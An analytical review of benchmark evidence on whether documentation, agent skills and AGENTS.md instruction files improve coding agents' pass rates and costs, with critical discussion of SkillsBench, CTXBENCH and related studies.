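Model size can't explain this range, but the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. The published truck example takes about ten lines. KOCO-BENCH functions average 52 lines, have to pass an average of 8.6 tests each, and belong to projects that average more than 60,000 lines. A model that has learned the right call from a manual can still fail such a task for many other reasons.

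The cases in the truck experiment were probably also much closer to the tests. Hundreds of tasks follow the same pattern of reading a signal and translating its value, so a solved case can show the import, the call and the form of the translation. Wang and colleagues attribute the large gain to highly relevant cases that contained this knowledge. They say the 39.6% baseline already had hand-picked examples and a carefully tuned prompt, so much of the gain came from matching the examples to each task.

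On DS-1000, the same method added 5.5 points. DS-1000's problems cover seven large public libraries, and the model had probably seen much of their documentation in training. Some retrieved examples may still have been close to the test problems, because the benchmark's 1,000 problems derive from only 451 questions on the website Stack Overflow. In Zhou and colleagues' shell-command tests, by contrast, no retrieved example could use the right command.

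Scoring also explains some of the difference. The KOCO-BENCH average gives four fields equal weight. Retrieval raised the score from 3.8% to 7.2% in reinforcement learning and from 3.9% to 5.8% in agent software, left it at zero in retrieval software, and lowered it from 22.2% to 16.7% in model optimisation. That drop probably comes from a single function, but it cancels both gains in the average. The average share of tests passed rose from 15.5% to 18.9%, so retrieval improved some programs that still failed.

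A company with thousands of similar internal functions could therefore see gains like those on the truck tasks, but it should not expect them when developers ask for something new. To check this, an evaluator can report separate pass rates for tasks with and without a close match in the case collection. Holding back whole families of tasks from the collection gives a stricter test.

KOCO-BENCH also tested an agent that could look up material itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 6.1% of the tasks with one prompt and 34.2% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which could read the collection and the project. On tasks involving retrieval software, the score rose from zero to 62.5%. Claude Code could also run and correct its programs, so the 28-point difference doesn't measure the value of the documentation alone. Running the agent without the collection would have separated the two effects.

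The agent processed about 620,000 tokens (pieces of text) per task, compared with 1,760 for the single prompt. Access to the material was not enough for weaker systems. Two open-source agents using Qwen2.5-Coder 32B solved 4.5% and 3.6% of tasks, while the model alone solved 5.2%. Jiang and colleagues found that these agents often repeated the same searches or lost track of the original request.

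### Documents an agent has to open

Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* compares a file that is always in the prompt with a skill that the agent has to open. Vercel develops Next.js, the web framework used in the tasks, so this is a vendor's test of its own product. Vercel chose functions from Next.js 16 that it believed models had not seen in training. Both the file and the skill gave access to documentation for the right version.

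| Setup | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% |
| Skill available | 53% |
| Skill available, with an instruction to use it | 79% |
| Documentation index in AGENTS.md | 100% |

The agent didn't open the skill in 56% of cases. This can't fully explain the lack of a gain, because the agent opened the skill in the other 44%. An instruction in AGENTS.md raised the share of cases in which the agent opened the skill to more than 95%, and the pass rate to 79%.

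The wording of that instruction mattered too. When told it must use the skill, the agent tended to start from the documentation and miss details of the project. In one task it wrote the page correctly but left out a necessary change to a configuration file. Telling the agent to explore the project first and then open the skill avoided this mistake.

The winning file was an eight-kilobyte index of file names, not the documentation itself, so the agent still had to open the right file. Vercel suggests the index worked because the agent no longer had to decide whether to look something up. But the index also came with an instruction to rely on the documentation over remembered knowledge. Testing the skill with the same instruction would show how much the index itself contributed.

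The test was also small. Next.js' *feat(next-codemod): add agents-md command for AI coding agents*, the code change that introduced the index, lists 19 tasks. Vercel's percentages correspond to 10, 10, 15 and 19 tasks solved, so each task is worth about five percentage points. Vercel revised the tasks during the project and shortened the index while checking that the score stayed at 100%. It doesn't report using a separate set of tasks for the final score.

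Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations* (2026), a broader run, supports the finding that access to the documentation helps. It gives results from 17 March for 12 combinations of model and agent on 21 tasks. Every combination solved two to seven more tasks with the documentation. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 71% to 100%, GPT 5.4 from 86% to 95%, and MiniMax M2.7 from 52% to 62%. According to a note, the second score shows the "additional evals that passed" with documentation. If that means the developers added newly solved tasks to the original total, the table cannot show tasks that passed without the documentation but failed with it. The table also leaves out skills, so it doesn't repeat the comparison between the two routes.

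Next.js now includes an AGENTS.md file in new projects by default, on the grounds that agents often fail to recognise when they should search. In a small later test by its developers, an agent without added documentation worked out the necessary changes by reading the installed framework's source code. It scored 7 out of 7, compared with 6 for an agent with the bundled documentation and 7 for one with a skill. The developers distrust the first score because two of the criteria were too loose, and they call all three results directional. Still, the test shows that an agent given a bare prompt can find domain knowledge in the installed files, so an evaluator has to check which files it opened.

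### Separating the content from the cost of finding it

Vercel's comparison changed the content, the instructions and the delivery all at once. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that separates two of these effects. Each agent attempts the same task under three conditions: with no skills, with skills a person selected for the task, and with a library the agent has to choose from. The task prompt is identical each time and never names a skill.

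Suppose an agent scores 40% without skills, 60% with the selected skills and 48% with the library. The selected skills add 20 points, but the agent loses 12 of them when it has to find the right skill itself. Comparing only the library with no skills would show a gain of 8 points but not whether to rewrite the skills or improve their descriptions. *SkillsBench* compared only the first two conditions, so its gains don't reflect the loss from searching.

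The design also controls for the harness and for memory. Every model runs in each of four harnesses, because harnesses differ in how they present skills. Each condition runs with memory on and with memory off, since an agent that remembers a successful attempt may no longer need the skill. With memory off, every run starts in a new workspace with no history. The logs record which skills the harness offered and which the agent loaded and used, so it's possible to tell whether the agent never opened a skill or opened it and got no benefit.

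The November 2026 paper describes the design but contains no results. With 11 models and three repeats, the full experiment would take 3,168 runs, but it covers only four tasks, two in materials science and two in biology. Dong and colleagues plan to estimate uncertainty by repeatedly sampling four tasks from these four with replacement. Only 35 combinations are possible, so the resulting intervals would be of little use for predicting performance on other tasks until the collection grows. They also keep the text of the skills private, so outsiders can't check it for leaked answers.

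## Written procedures for coding agents

A skill describes how to carry out a kind of work, including which functions to call and how to check the result, while a documentation page describes what a library's functions do. Dong and colleagues point out that almost all the evidence on how much skills help comes from tests with hand-picked skills. The largest body of this evidence comes from *SkillsBench*, by Li and colleagues.

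### How a skill is built and loaded

A skill's folder has one required file, SKILL.md. The file begins with the skill's name and a one-line description, followed by the instructions. The folder may also hold scripts for the agent to run and reference documents for it to read. A skill for the earthkit-meteo library might contain this SKILL.md, along with a script:

```
---
name: earthkit-thermo
description: Compute potential temperature with earthkit-meteo.
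  Use for tables of weather-station or balloon data.
---
1. Find the unit of every pressure and temperature column.
2. Convert pressure to pascals and temperature to kelvin.
3. Call potential_temperature(t, p), temperature first.
4. Check the values near the ground. About 1,000 K means that
   the pressure is still in hectopascals.
```

For a whole table, run scripts/add_theta.py.
```

Only a skill's name and description appear in the agent's prompt until the agent opens the skill's file. A large collection of skills therefore takes up little space in the prompt, but the agent may not open a useful skill if its description is vague.

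*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a skill by four parts: a condition for when it applies, a policy for what to do, a condition for when to stop, and an interface for calling it. A skill differs from a tool, which performs a single call, and from a plan, which serves a single session. In a SKILL.md file, often only the description states when the skill applies, and the format does not require a stopping condition.

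Li and colleagues define skills more narrowly, requiring how-to guidance for a whole class of tasks. They exclude API documentation and isolated examples, but concede that the boundary isn't absolute. Most public skills are simple. Of the 767,430 skill folders they could download, 60% contained only a SKILL.md file.

### 87 tasks with and without skills

The latest version of *SkillsBench* has 87 tasks in eight domains, including software engineering, natural science, office work and cybersecurity. Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and software. A script, rather than a language model, checks the result. The developers estimate that a specialist would need more than an hour for 81 of the tasks. The task statement is the same whether or not the agent has skills, and it never names a skill.

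Fifteen of the 18 combinations of model and harness use the open-source OpenHands. The other three pair a model with its own developer's harness. Each combination attempted every task three times in each condition, for a total of 9,396 runs. Skills raised the mean pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points. These scores include partial credit for some runs, but the share of fully solved runs rose by almost the same amount, from 31.3% to 47.7%.

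The gains ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 points. The table shows six combinations, ordered by how often the agent used at least one of the task's skills.

| Harness and model | Runs that used a skill | Bare | With skills | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.4% | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.9% | 45.7% | 54.1% | 8.4 |
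| OpenHands, GLM 5.1 | 76.2% | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 33.8% | 52.8% | 19.0 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 46.4% | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro used skills far more often in Gemini CLI than in OpenHands and also gained more there. In OpenHands, it solved the task in 68.7% of the runs in which it used a skill and, based on the published figures, in about 34% of the others, almost exactly its score without skills. This suggests that it would have gained more by using skills more often, although it may also have used them more often on tasks it could solve. Failure to use skills cannot explain all the variation in gains, since Claude Opus 4.8 used them in most runs and gained only 8.4 points.

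Skills also lowered the average cost of a run from $22.70 to $14.02 with Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenHands, but raised it from $0.84 to $1.88 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Vals AI, a testing company, has since run Li and colleagues' benchmark on newer models. Its page of 19 November 2026 lists gains of 17.6 to 25.4 points for ten models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.6, so skills still help some recent models considerably. However, the same model's gain can vary between testers. In OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 21.2 points in Vals AI's runs and 13.6 in the original ones. Its scores with skills were similar, at 49.1% and 47.2%, so most of the difference came from the runs without skills.

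Readers will also find figures from the paper's first version, which tested seven combinations on 84 tasks. These are not directly comparable with the newer figures. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), which tests a method for improving skills, compared the current 87 tasks with an earlier set of 86. Only 79 tasks appear in both sets, and the developers changed the instructions, skills or environments of some of those.

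### A few tasks with very large gains

The average gain from skills was 28.8 points in natural science and 11.6 in software engineering. Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most with specialised procedures and strict formats, and least where a model already has a good approach. This is plausible because models' training data includes a lot of ordinary software, but a few tasks strongly affect both averages.

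In software engineering, the score on one task about replaying requests to a language model's cache rose from 1.9% to 94.4%. By a rough calculation, the other 15 tasks in that domain gained about 6 points on average. Four of the 14 natural-science tasks gained more than 55 points each, and the remaining ten gained about 15. Across the benchmark, the ten tasks with the largest gains improved by 67 points on average and account for almost half the overall gain, while the other 77 improved by about 10.

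The average of 16.6 combines some tasks that the agents could hardly do without the skill with many where it made little difference. The results for individual tasks are therefore a better guide to what a team can expect from a skill.

### What the flood skills supplied

One of the ten tasks asks the agent to identify flood-risk stations from the US Geological Survey's river measurements. The pass rate rose from 1.9% (1 of 54 runs) to 68.5% (37 of 54).

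According to the paper's case study, the skill specifies the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, a standard statistical method for estimating how often floods of a given size occur. But copies of two of the task's skill files, from February and April 2026, contain a simpler method and don't mention Log-Pearson. Agent Skills' *NWS Flood Thresholds Guide* gives the source of the National Weather Service's official flood levels, and Open Skill Index's *Skillsbench flood-detection* shows how to compare river measurements with them. A separate audit in the paper attributes the gain to the data source and a quirk in reading the file. That explanation fits the two skill files better than the case study does.

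| Content of the two skill files | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| Web address of the Weather Service's table of flood levels | A fact |
| Warning that the rows have 44 values under 43 headings, with code to drop the last | A workaround |
| Advice to use the "flood stage" column rather than the action, moderate or major level | A domain convention |
| Rule to compare each day's highest water level with the threshold | A procedure |
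| Code that counts flood days at every station | Much of the program |
| Output columns `station_id` and `flood_days`, only for stations that flooded | An output format |

The warning about the 44 values matters because Pandas, by default, treats the first value in such a row as a label. Each heading is then matched with the neighbouring column's values, and the program may use the wrong flood level without raising an error. An agent could discover this by inspecting the file, but not from knowledge about rivers.

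The files contain most of the code needed to find the stations that flooded, but not the final list of those stations. An agent that follows the files mainly has to supply the right stations and dates. The score with skills therefore measures whether the agent can find, adapt and run a solution that someone else has largely written.

The last row of the table is harder to interpret, because the skill either repeats output columns that the task statement already specifies or supplies a requirement that the task left out. The choice of flood level raises the same problem, since counting only moderate floods would be reasonable unless the task said otherwise.

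The two pass rates cannot show how much each kind of content contributed. An evaluator could measure this by moving all format requirements into the task statement, then deleting the remaining parts of the skill one at a time, as Chen and colleagues did with documentation pages.

### Details that the checker requires

The same question applies to the other tasks with large gains. Li and colleagues compared runs on the ten tasks and found that the most helpful skills included ready-made scripts, data sources, and the exact file formats and result properties that the checker tests. They advise people who write skills to concentrate on "verifier-facing detail an agent cannot infer". Following this advice would raise scores, but a task is underspecified if an agent cannot infer such a detail from the task or from knowledge of the field.

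In one task, the agent calculates an object's mass from a 3D scan. The hand-picked skill includes a warning not to assume that the file uses millimetres. The developers changed the checker to also accept the millimetre interpretation ten days after a set of runs with agent-written skills. Both interpretations were evidently defensible, so the hand-picked skill had been resolving an ambiguity in the task.

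In another task, an agent has to calculate an earthquake's distance from a plate boundary. The expected answer is 3,878 km, and the checker allows an error of only 0.01 km. At this distance, treating the Earth as a perfect sphere instead of a slightly flattened one can change the answer by several kilometres. To pass, the agent therefore has to use the same method as the reference solution, which a skill can specify. Skills raised the pass rate on this task from 3.7% to 68.5%.

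Other gains seem to come more from teaching the agent a procedure. One task calls for a spreadsheet with Excel pivot tables, which summarise data interactively. Without the skill, Codex loaded the right data but built ordinary tables. The skill explained how to create real pivot tables with the openpyxl library, and the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 40.7%.

The developers required that a knowledgeable person could solve each task from its statement without the skill, and ran automated checks for mismatches between the statement and the tests. These measures make underspecified tasks less likely, but the scan task shows that some remained. The paper doesn't estimate how much of the 16.6-point gain comes from skills filling gaps in the task statements.

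### Length and number of skills

The developers also grouped the tasks by the total length of their SKILL.md files and by the number of skills. The normalised gains are calculated from the published pass rates.

| Group | Tasks | Bare | With skills | Gain (points) | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact text | 22 | 37.6% | 56.6% | 19.0 | 30% |
| Standard length | 22 | 19.8% | 41.2% | 21.5 | 27% |
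| Detailed text | 38 | 39.3% | 53.8% | 14.5 | 24% |
| Comprehensive text | 5 | 39.3% | 40.0% | 0.7 | 1% |
| One skill | 23 | 32.2% | 50.2% | 18.0 | 27% |
| Two or three skills | 43 | 34.4% | 53.4% | 19.0 | 29% |
| Four or more skills | 21 | 34.8% | 44.9% | 10.1 | 15% |

Li and colleagues conclude that focused guidance works better than exhaustive documentation. They call these comparisons ablations, which usually means removing part of something and measuring the effect, but the short and long skills here belong to different tasks. Complicated tasks may both need longer skills and gain less from any text.

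The figure for comprehensive documentation also rests on only five tasks. If one of them had gained as much as the flood task, the average would have been about 13 points higher. The smaller gain with four or more skills rests on 21 tasks and deserves more weight, but it also comes from comparing different tasks. The results are a good reason to start with a short skill. To learn whether a long one should be shortened, an evaluator has to run both versions on the same tasks.

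### Why thirteen tasks got worse

Average scores fell with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. The developers read runs from both conditions and found three recurring explanations.

- **The skill's method was too heavy.** On a task about adaptive cruise control, for example, the skill steered agents towards a more elaborate optimisation method and away from a simpler route to a valid answer.
- **A general recipe displaced a better approach.** This happened on tasks about scheduling exams and translating Python to Scala, where agents did slightly better by writing and debugging code in their own way.
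- **The skill led to a tool that the agent couldn't debug.** One such task was to write rules for Suricata, a program that detects intrusions on a network.

In each case, the skill presented one method as correct without stating when to avoid it or what to do if it failed. The developers propose that every skill state its expected cost, the limits of its use and a simpler alternative.

The advice is sensible, but the evidence for these explanations is weak because the losses are small. Each task had 54 runs per condition, so the largest loss, 7.4 points, is four fewer successful runs, and the 1.9-point loss on the Scala task is one. Differences of this size can easily arise by chance. The results suggest that a good skill rarely lowers the average over many models by much, though a particular model may lose more on a particular task.

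### Skills that agents wrote themselves

Li and colleagues tested whether agents could write their own skills, so that the gains would not depend on a human expert. They gave one agent the task and Anthropic's guide to creating skills, and told it to write reusable skills without solving the task. In a separate session, a new agent attempted the task with those skills but without access to the first agent's reasoning.

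| Harness and model | Bare | Self-written skills | Hand-picked skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Self-written skills lowered scores by 8.1 to 11.5 points. To find out why, the developers examined a small number of runs, most of which they chose because the conditions gave very different results.

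In 10 of 12 audited runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, there was no sign that the agent had listed or opened the new skills. In Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes used up the time for the task, because both sessions ran within the same trial. On a task about converting a 3D model, the agent writing the skill produced a correct file but saved it elsewhere because it had been instructed not to solve the task.

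When agents did use the skills, they sometimes repeated serious errors from them. On the scan task, the self-written skill confidently described the file as being in millimetres and included a script based on that assumption. Both solving agents ran the script without questioning it, and the calculated mass was wrong by a factor of about a thousand.

The clearest success came from answer leakage. The task was to fix a web page whose elements jumped around, and the agent that wrote the skill had worked in the same environment as the test. The skill listed the faulty components and every page element that the checker inspected. Agents in Claude Code passed every time with this skill and never with the hand-picked one.

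These explanations account for only part of the drop. An unread skill should leave the score near the bare level rather than 11 points below it, and the competition for time affected only Claude Code, which had the smallest drop. The developers also divided by the full number of runs even when some were missing. If missing runs count as zero, they account for up to about 3 points of the drop with Gemini CLI and 1 with the other two.

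Li and colleagues acknowledge that the result combines the effects of the skills' quality, the difficulty of finding them, and interference between the two sessions. The result shows only that this way of producing skills did not work, and models may still be able to write good ones. A cleaner test would present the self-written skills in the same way as the hand-picked ones and record whether the agent opened them.

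### How the choice of tasks and skills shapes the average

The 87 tasks were selected from 400 submissions by 142 contributors. Reviewers ran candidate tasks with and without skills and rejected those where skills made no measurable difference. They also rejected tasks that agents could solve without procedural guidance. BenchFlow's *SkillsBench v1.1*, the official release page, also states a goal of choosing tasks on which the best systems score below 50%.

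This selection makes sense for a benchmark that compares how well agents use skills, since a task that no skill can affect would contribute nothing. But it means the 16.6 points don't estimate the gain on tasks in general. If half of a company's tasks were like these and skills didn't affect the other half, the average gain would be about 8 points.

The benchmark's skills also scored higher than public skills, averaging 10.1 versus 6.2 on a 12-point quality scale that the developers devised. Li and colleagues describe their setting as optimistic for this reason, and because real agents often have to work with skills that don't fully match the task.

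The skills may also match the tasks too closely. The rules prohibit skills from including file names, constants and other values from the task, commands that solve it, and expected outputs. An automated agent screened every submission for such leaks, and human reviewers also checked the skills. However, *SkillsBench Review*, an independent critique of the paper's first version, found that every skill file it examined came from the author of the task it accompanied. One skill for analysing hedge funds' stock holdings included a script to compare the second and third quarters of 2025, the same quarters as the task. Its author had clearly written the script with this task in mind, though it did not contain the answer.

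The benchmark has no control condition with irrelevant text of equal length, so extra text alone could explain part of the gain. The developers reply that self-written skills also added text without producing a gain, but they concede that this comparison has other problems. Extra length is unlikely to explain a rise from 1.9% to 68.5%, but it is harder to rule out for gains of a few points. The missing comparisons within a skill matter more in practice, because the results do not separate the effect of the instructions from that of the scripts.

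*SkillsBench Review* proposes having different people write the task and the skill. The skill's author would see only a general description of the task, such as comparing funds' quarterly filings to find changes in their holdings, and would have to write guidance that works for any two quarters. The measured gain would probably be smaller, but it would better estimate what a team can expect when applying an existing skill to a new task.

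## Instruction files for a code repository

Unlike a skill, a repository instruction file covers a whole project and is always in the agent's prompt. The two common names are AGENTS.md, which many agents read, and CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code reads. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) looked at 22,854 popular, active repositories and found one or both files in 26.3% of them. Where a repository has both, CLAUDE.md usually just refers the agent to AGENTS.md.

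A file for a small weather project might look like this:

```
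## Layout
src/thermo/ holds the calculations. src/stations/ reads the data.

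## Commands
Install with `uv sync`.
Test one file with `uv run pytest tests/test_thermo.py`.
The full test suite takes 25 minutes.

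## Conventions
Follow PEP 8 and add type hints.
Public functions take and return SI units.
Record every visible change in CHANGELOG.md.
```

Here `uv` is a tool that installs Python packages and runs programs, and PEP 8 is Python's style guide. Real files have similar contents. *Agent READMEs* (2025) examined 2,300 of them. About 70% gave implementation details, 68% described the architecture and 62% listed commands for building and running the project, according to the summary in *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026). Only 14.5% covered security.

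Developers expected instruction files to help agents find the right code sooner, run the right commands and follow the project's style, and so finish more tasks. Companies that make coding agents recommend the files, and several of their products include a command that makes the agent write one.

### Four agents with and without a file

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested this expectation on two sets of tasks. The first was SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 tasks based on bug reports and requests from popular Python projects. The agent edits the project's code and succeeds if the edited code passes tests the agent has not seen. None of these projects had an instruction file, so each agent wrote one using the command recommended by the agent's developer.

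To test instruction files written by developers, the researchers built CTXBENCH (called AGENTBENCH in an earlier version of the paper), which has 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories. They started from 5,694 pull requests. Many had no usable description or tests, so a model wrote both, using the original code change as a guide. The researchers checked that the new tests failed before the change and passed after it. In 25 tasks, they removed test requirements that the description didn't mention.

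Each agent attempted every task once per condition. The table shows the pass rates on CTXBENCH.

| Harness and model | No file | Model-written file | Developers' file | Gain from developers' file (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% | −2.9 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% | 2.9 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% | 1.5 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% | 7.9 |
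| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% | 2.4 |

Model-written files lowered the average by about 2 points on CTXBENCH and 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite. Developers' files raised it by 2.4 points (p = 0.21), so chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in five. The gain was 13 more successes in 552 runs, and 11 of them came from Qwen3-30B-Coder, the weakest of the four models.

The reported 7% advantage of developers' files over model-written ones is relative, since the two averages differ by 4.2 points, which is about 7% of 57.8. The 4% increase for developers' files and 3% decrease for model-written ones in the February version's introduction also appear to be relative. That version's abstract says that instruction files tend to reduce success. The later version describes both effects as marginal and not statistically significant, which fits the data better.

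The evidence on cost is much clearer. Model-written files raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBENCH. The paper reports an increase of "at most 19%" for developers' files, but its cost figures show an average increase of 19% across the four models and an increase of 42% for GPT-5.2. The increases in cost and in the number of steps were statistically significant for both kinds of file.

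Agents failed to benefit from the files even though the logs suggest they didn't ignore them. They used `uv` an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Some of this difference may arise because projects that mention `uv` are more likely to need it, but agents also used it more with a file than without one on the same tasks. Agents with a file also ran more tests and searched and read more of the project's code.

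Agents explored more, but they needed about as many steps as without instruction files to reach a file that the original change had modified, even though eight of the 12 files written by developers included an overview of the code. GPT-5.1 mini needed more steps. It often searched for the instruction file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, although the harness had already put the text in its prompt.

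Gloaguen and colleagues also deleted the sections on testing, tools or the code overview from the model-written files and ran GPT-5.2 again. None of the deletions changed its pass rate significantly, but deleting the testing section reduced the cost by 21% on CTXBENCH and 16% on SWE-bench Lite.

### What the near-misses lacked

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tested newer models and examined their failures. The 17 tasks came from three Python projects: the package manager pdm, Google's Firebase library and the compiler opshin. Codex with GPT-5.5 ran on all 17 tasks and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 15, with three runs per task in each condition. After exclusions, 288 runs remained.

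Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 53.3% of its runs with no file and 55.6% with the full AGENTS.md in its prompt. GPT-5.5 solved 58.8% without the file and 56.9% with it. In a third condition, the agents could look up information in project notes, which for two of the projects were 10 to 18 times as long as AGENTS.md. Claude solved 55.6% in this condition and GPT-5.5 solved 52.9%, so neither did better than with AGENTS.md.

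None of these differences exceeds three runs, and most tasks either always passed or always failed, regardless of what the agent had read. The sample is too small to rule out a useful effect, since Khatri's simulation showed that the design would often miss even a 30-point gain. The inspection of failures is therefore more informative. Khatri looked for near-misses, in which only one to four tests failed, because one more fact might have fixed them.

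| Task | What went wrong | Khatri's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| opshin 510 | The agent built the required optimisation but introduced a bug | Engineering precision |
| Firebase 907 | The agent retried failed requests instead of renewing the login token in advance | Choice of design |
| opshin 554 | The agent found the relevant rule in the code but connected the check wrongly | Exact behaviour required |
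| opshin 593 | The agent did not work out how the compiler should narrow a variable's type after a check | Reasoning about types |

Khatri concludes that the agents lacked implementation skill rather than knowledge of the repository. This is convincing for the first and last tasks but less clear for the other two, because a sentence such as "renew tokens before they expire" could have changed the design, and a task statement can specify exact behaviour. These failures show that the existing files did not contain the missing help. A file written with such problems in mind might contain it, but Khatri leaves that question open.

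A follow-up on the Firebase task and opshin 554 tested whether the existing files could turn a near-miss into a success. GPT-5.5 failed all 18 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed every attempt at the opshin task. It solved the Firebase task in two of three attempts without a file, one of three with AGENTS.md, and none of three with the longer notes. Three attempts per condition are too few to show that the material did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

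### Faster runs and higher bills

In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured efficiency rather than success. They ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex on 124 small pull requests from 10 repositories, with and without the developers' AGENTS.md. The file cut the median time from 99 to 70 seconds (28.6%) and median output tokens by 16.6%. They inspected 50 results to rule out empty or trivial changes but did not test whether the code was correct, so the faster runs could still have produced worse code.

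Part of the conflict with Gloaguen and colleagues comes from the choice of measure. The instruction file lengthens the input, and the median number of input tokens in Lulla and colleagues' runs rose by 3.4%. Output made up less than 2% of the tokens, so the median total rose slightly even though the agent wrote less and finished sooner. The average total fell by about 10%, which suggests that the file prevented some very long runs.

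Khatri attributes the savings to the mechanics of adding text to the prompt, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a longer prompt by itself adds tokens.

The choice of measure does not fully explain the difference in results either. Gloaguen and colleagues tested a closely related model, GPT-5.2, in the same harness. With the developers' files, it took more steps and used 20% more reasoning tokens (the text a model generates while working out what to do). The remaining difference may come from the files and tasks. Lulla and colleagues kept only repositories whose file described the project, its structure and its conventions, and limited tasks to changes of at most 100 lines and five files. The original changes in CTXBENCH averaged 119 lines, and some were far larger.

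The content of the file can increase or reduce the agent's work. An instruction to test thoroughly adds work, which would explain the savings when Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the testing section. In opshin, by contrast, the file includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With that warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and the average time fell from 45 to 34 minutes. It is plausible that the warning caused this saving, but the comparison covers only five tasks, Codex showed no such saving, and Khatri calls the result exploratory.

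### Why the gains are close to zero

The gain of 2.4 points from a project's own instructions is much smaller than the 24 to 41 points that library documentation added to average pass rates in Chen and colleagues' tests. The main difference is that the models in those tests had to answer from a single prompt, while a coding agent can open the source code, the configuration and the README even without an instruction file.

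To test this explanation, Gloaguen and colleagues let the agents write their instruction files, then deleted the documentation folder, the example code and all other Markdown files (the plain-text format of most project documentation). Model-written files now raised the pass rate by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. This supports the idea that model-written files mostly repeat existing documentation. The comparison favours the model-written files, though, because the agents had read the documentation before it was deleted. It also leaves out Claude Code, which was too expensive to include.

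Even then, the gain is small because the source code remains available. A guide may matter more to an agent that can't read much of the code. Shepard and Albrecht (2026), in *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, limited the prompt of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a small open model, to 16,000 tokens. The model invented small bugs in each repository, tried to fix them and revised its guide when it failed. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark, it solved an average of 25.5% without a guide, 28.3% with an unrevised guide and 33.0% with the revised one over four trials.

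The revised guides mainly helped the agent produce a change that the benchmark could test, which it did for 56.2% of tasks instead of 41.7%. About 59% of those changes passed, with little difference between conditions. In many of the additional successes, the bug report named a public function but the code that needed fixing was in a less obvious internal file. An agent allowed to explore more might find that file without a guide. The guides may also have leaked answers, because Shepard and Albrecht wrote each one from a single version of the repository. If that version was later than the one used in a task, the guide could reflect the finished fix.

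Another likely reason is that Python and its tools are common in training data, so a model may not need to read how to run `pytest`. Gloaguen and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest testing less common languages. Khatri also used only Python projects, so neither study can show whether a file would help more with an unusual build system.

Scoring also matters because benchmark tests check what the program does, while many instructions concern how the code looks or what else the developer should update. The weather project's file is an example.

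| Instruction | Can the agent find it in the repository? | Would a test of behaviour reward it? |
|---|---|---|
| Where the calculations are | Yes, by listing the folders | Only if the agent would otherwise edit the wrong file |
| Install with `uv sync` | Usually, from the configuration | Only indirectly |
| The full suite takes 25 minutes | Perhaps only by running it | No, but it saves time |
| PEP 8 and type hints | Yes, from the existing code | No |
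| SI units | Usually, from similar functions | Yes |
| Update CHANGELOG.md | Perhaps, from earlier changes | No |

In data from *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026), following a project's conventions was only weakly related to passing tests. Sharma wrote instruction files for the SWE-bench Lite projects from their existing documentation and settings, turned the rules into automatic checks, and ran GPT-5.2 with the files in its prompt. Of the 201 changes that broke no checked rule, 110 passed the benchmark's tests (55%). Of the 99 that broke at least one, 49 passed (49%). A difference this size could easily be chance, and an agent could evidently ignore a convention and still get full credit.

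Finally, the task descriptions in CTXBENCH already supply a lot of detail. When Gloaguen and colleagues rewrote the SWE-bench Lite descriptions in the same way, GPT-5.2's pass rate without an instruction file rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and Qwen3-30B-Coder's rose from 30.3% to 46.9%. The model that rewrote the descriptions had seen the correct change and could have leaked it, although a check of 10% of the CTXBENCH tasks found no leaked solutions. A clear task description therefore raised pass rates far more than general advice about the project did. CTXBENCH also includes tasks whether or not an instruction file could help with them, whereas *SkillsBench* rejected tasks on which skills made no difference.

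### Whether agents follow the conventions

A file that leaves the pass rate unchanged can still be useful if it makes the code fit the project. The cleanest evidence comes from an artificial rule that Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* They added one instruction to the end of the developers' files in 86 CTXBENCH tasks, requiring the comment `# @tracked` directly below the first line of every Python function that the agent added or changed. They worded the rule in four ways and counted a run as compliant only if every such function had the comment.

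| Harness and model | "Add ..." | "Add ..., because ..." | "If you add ..." | "Never add ... without" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
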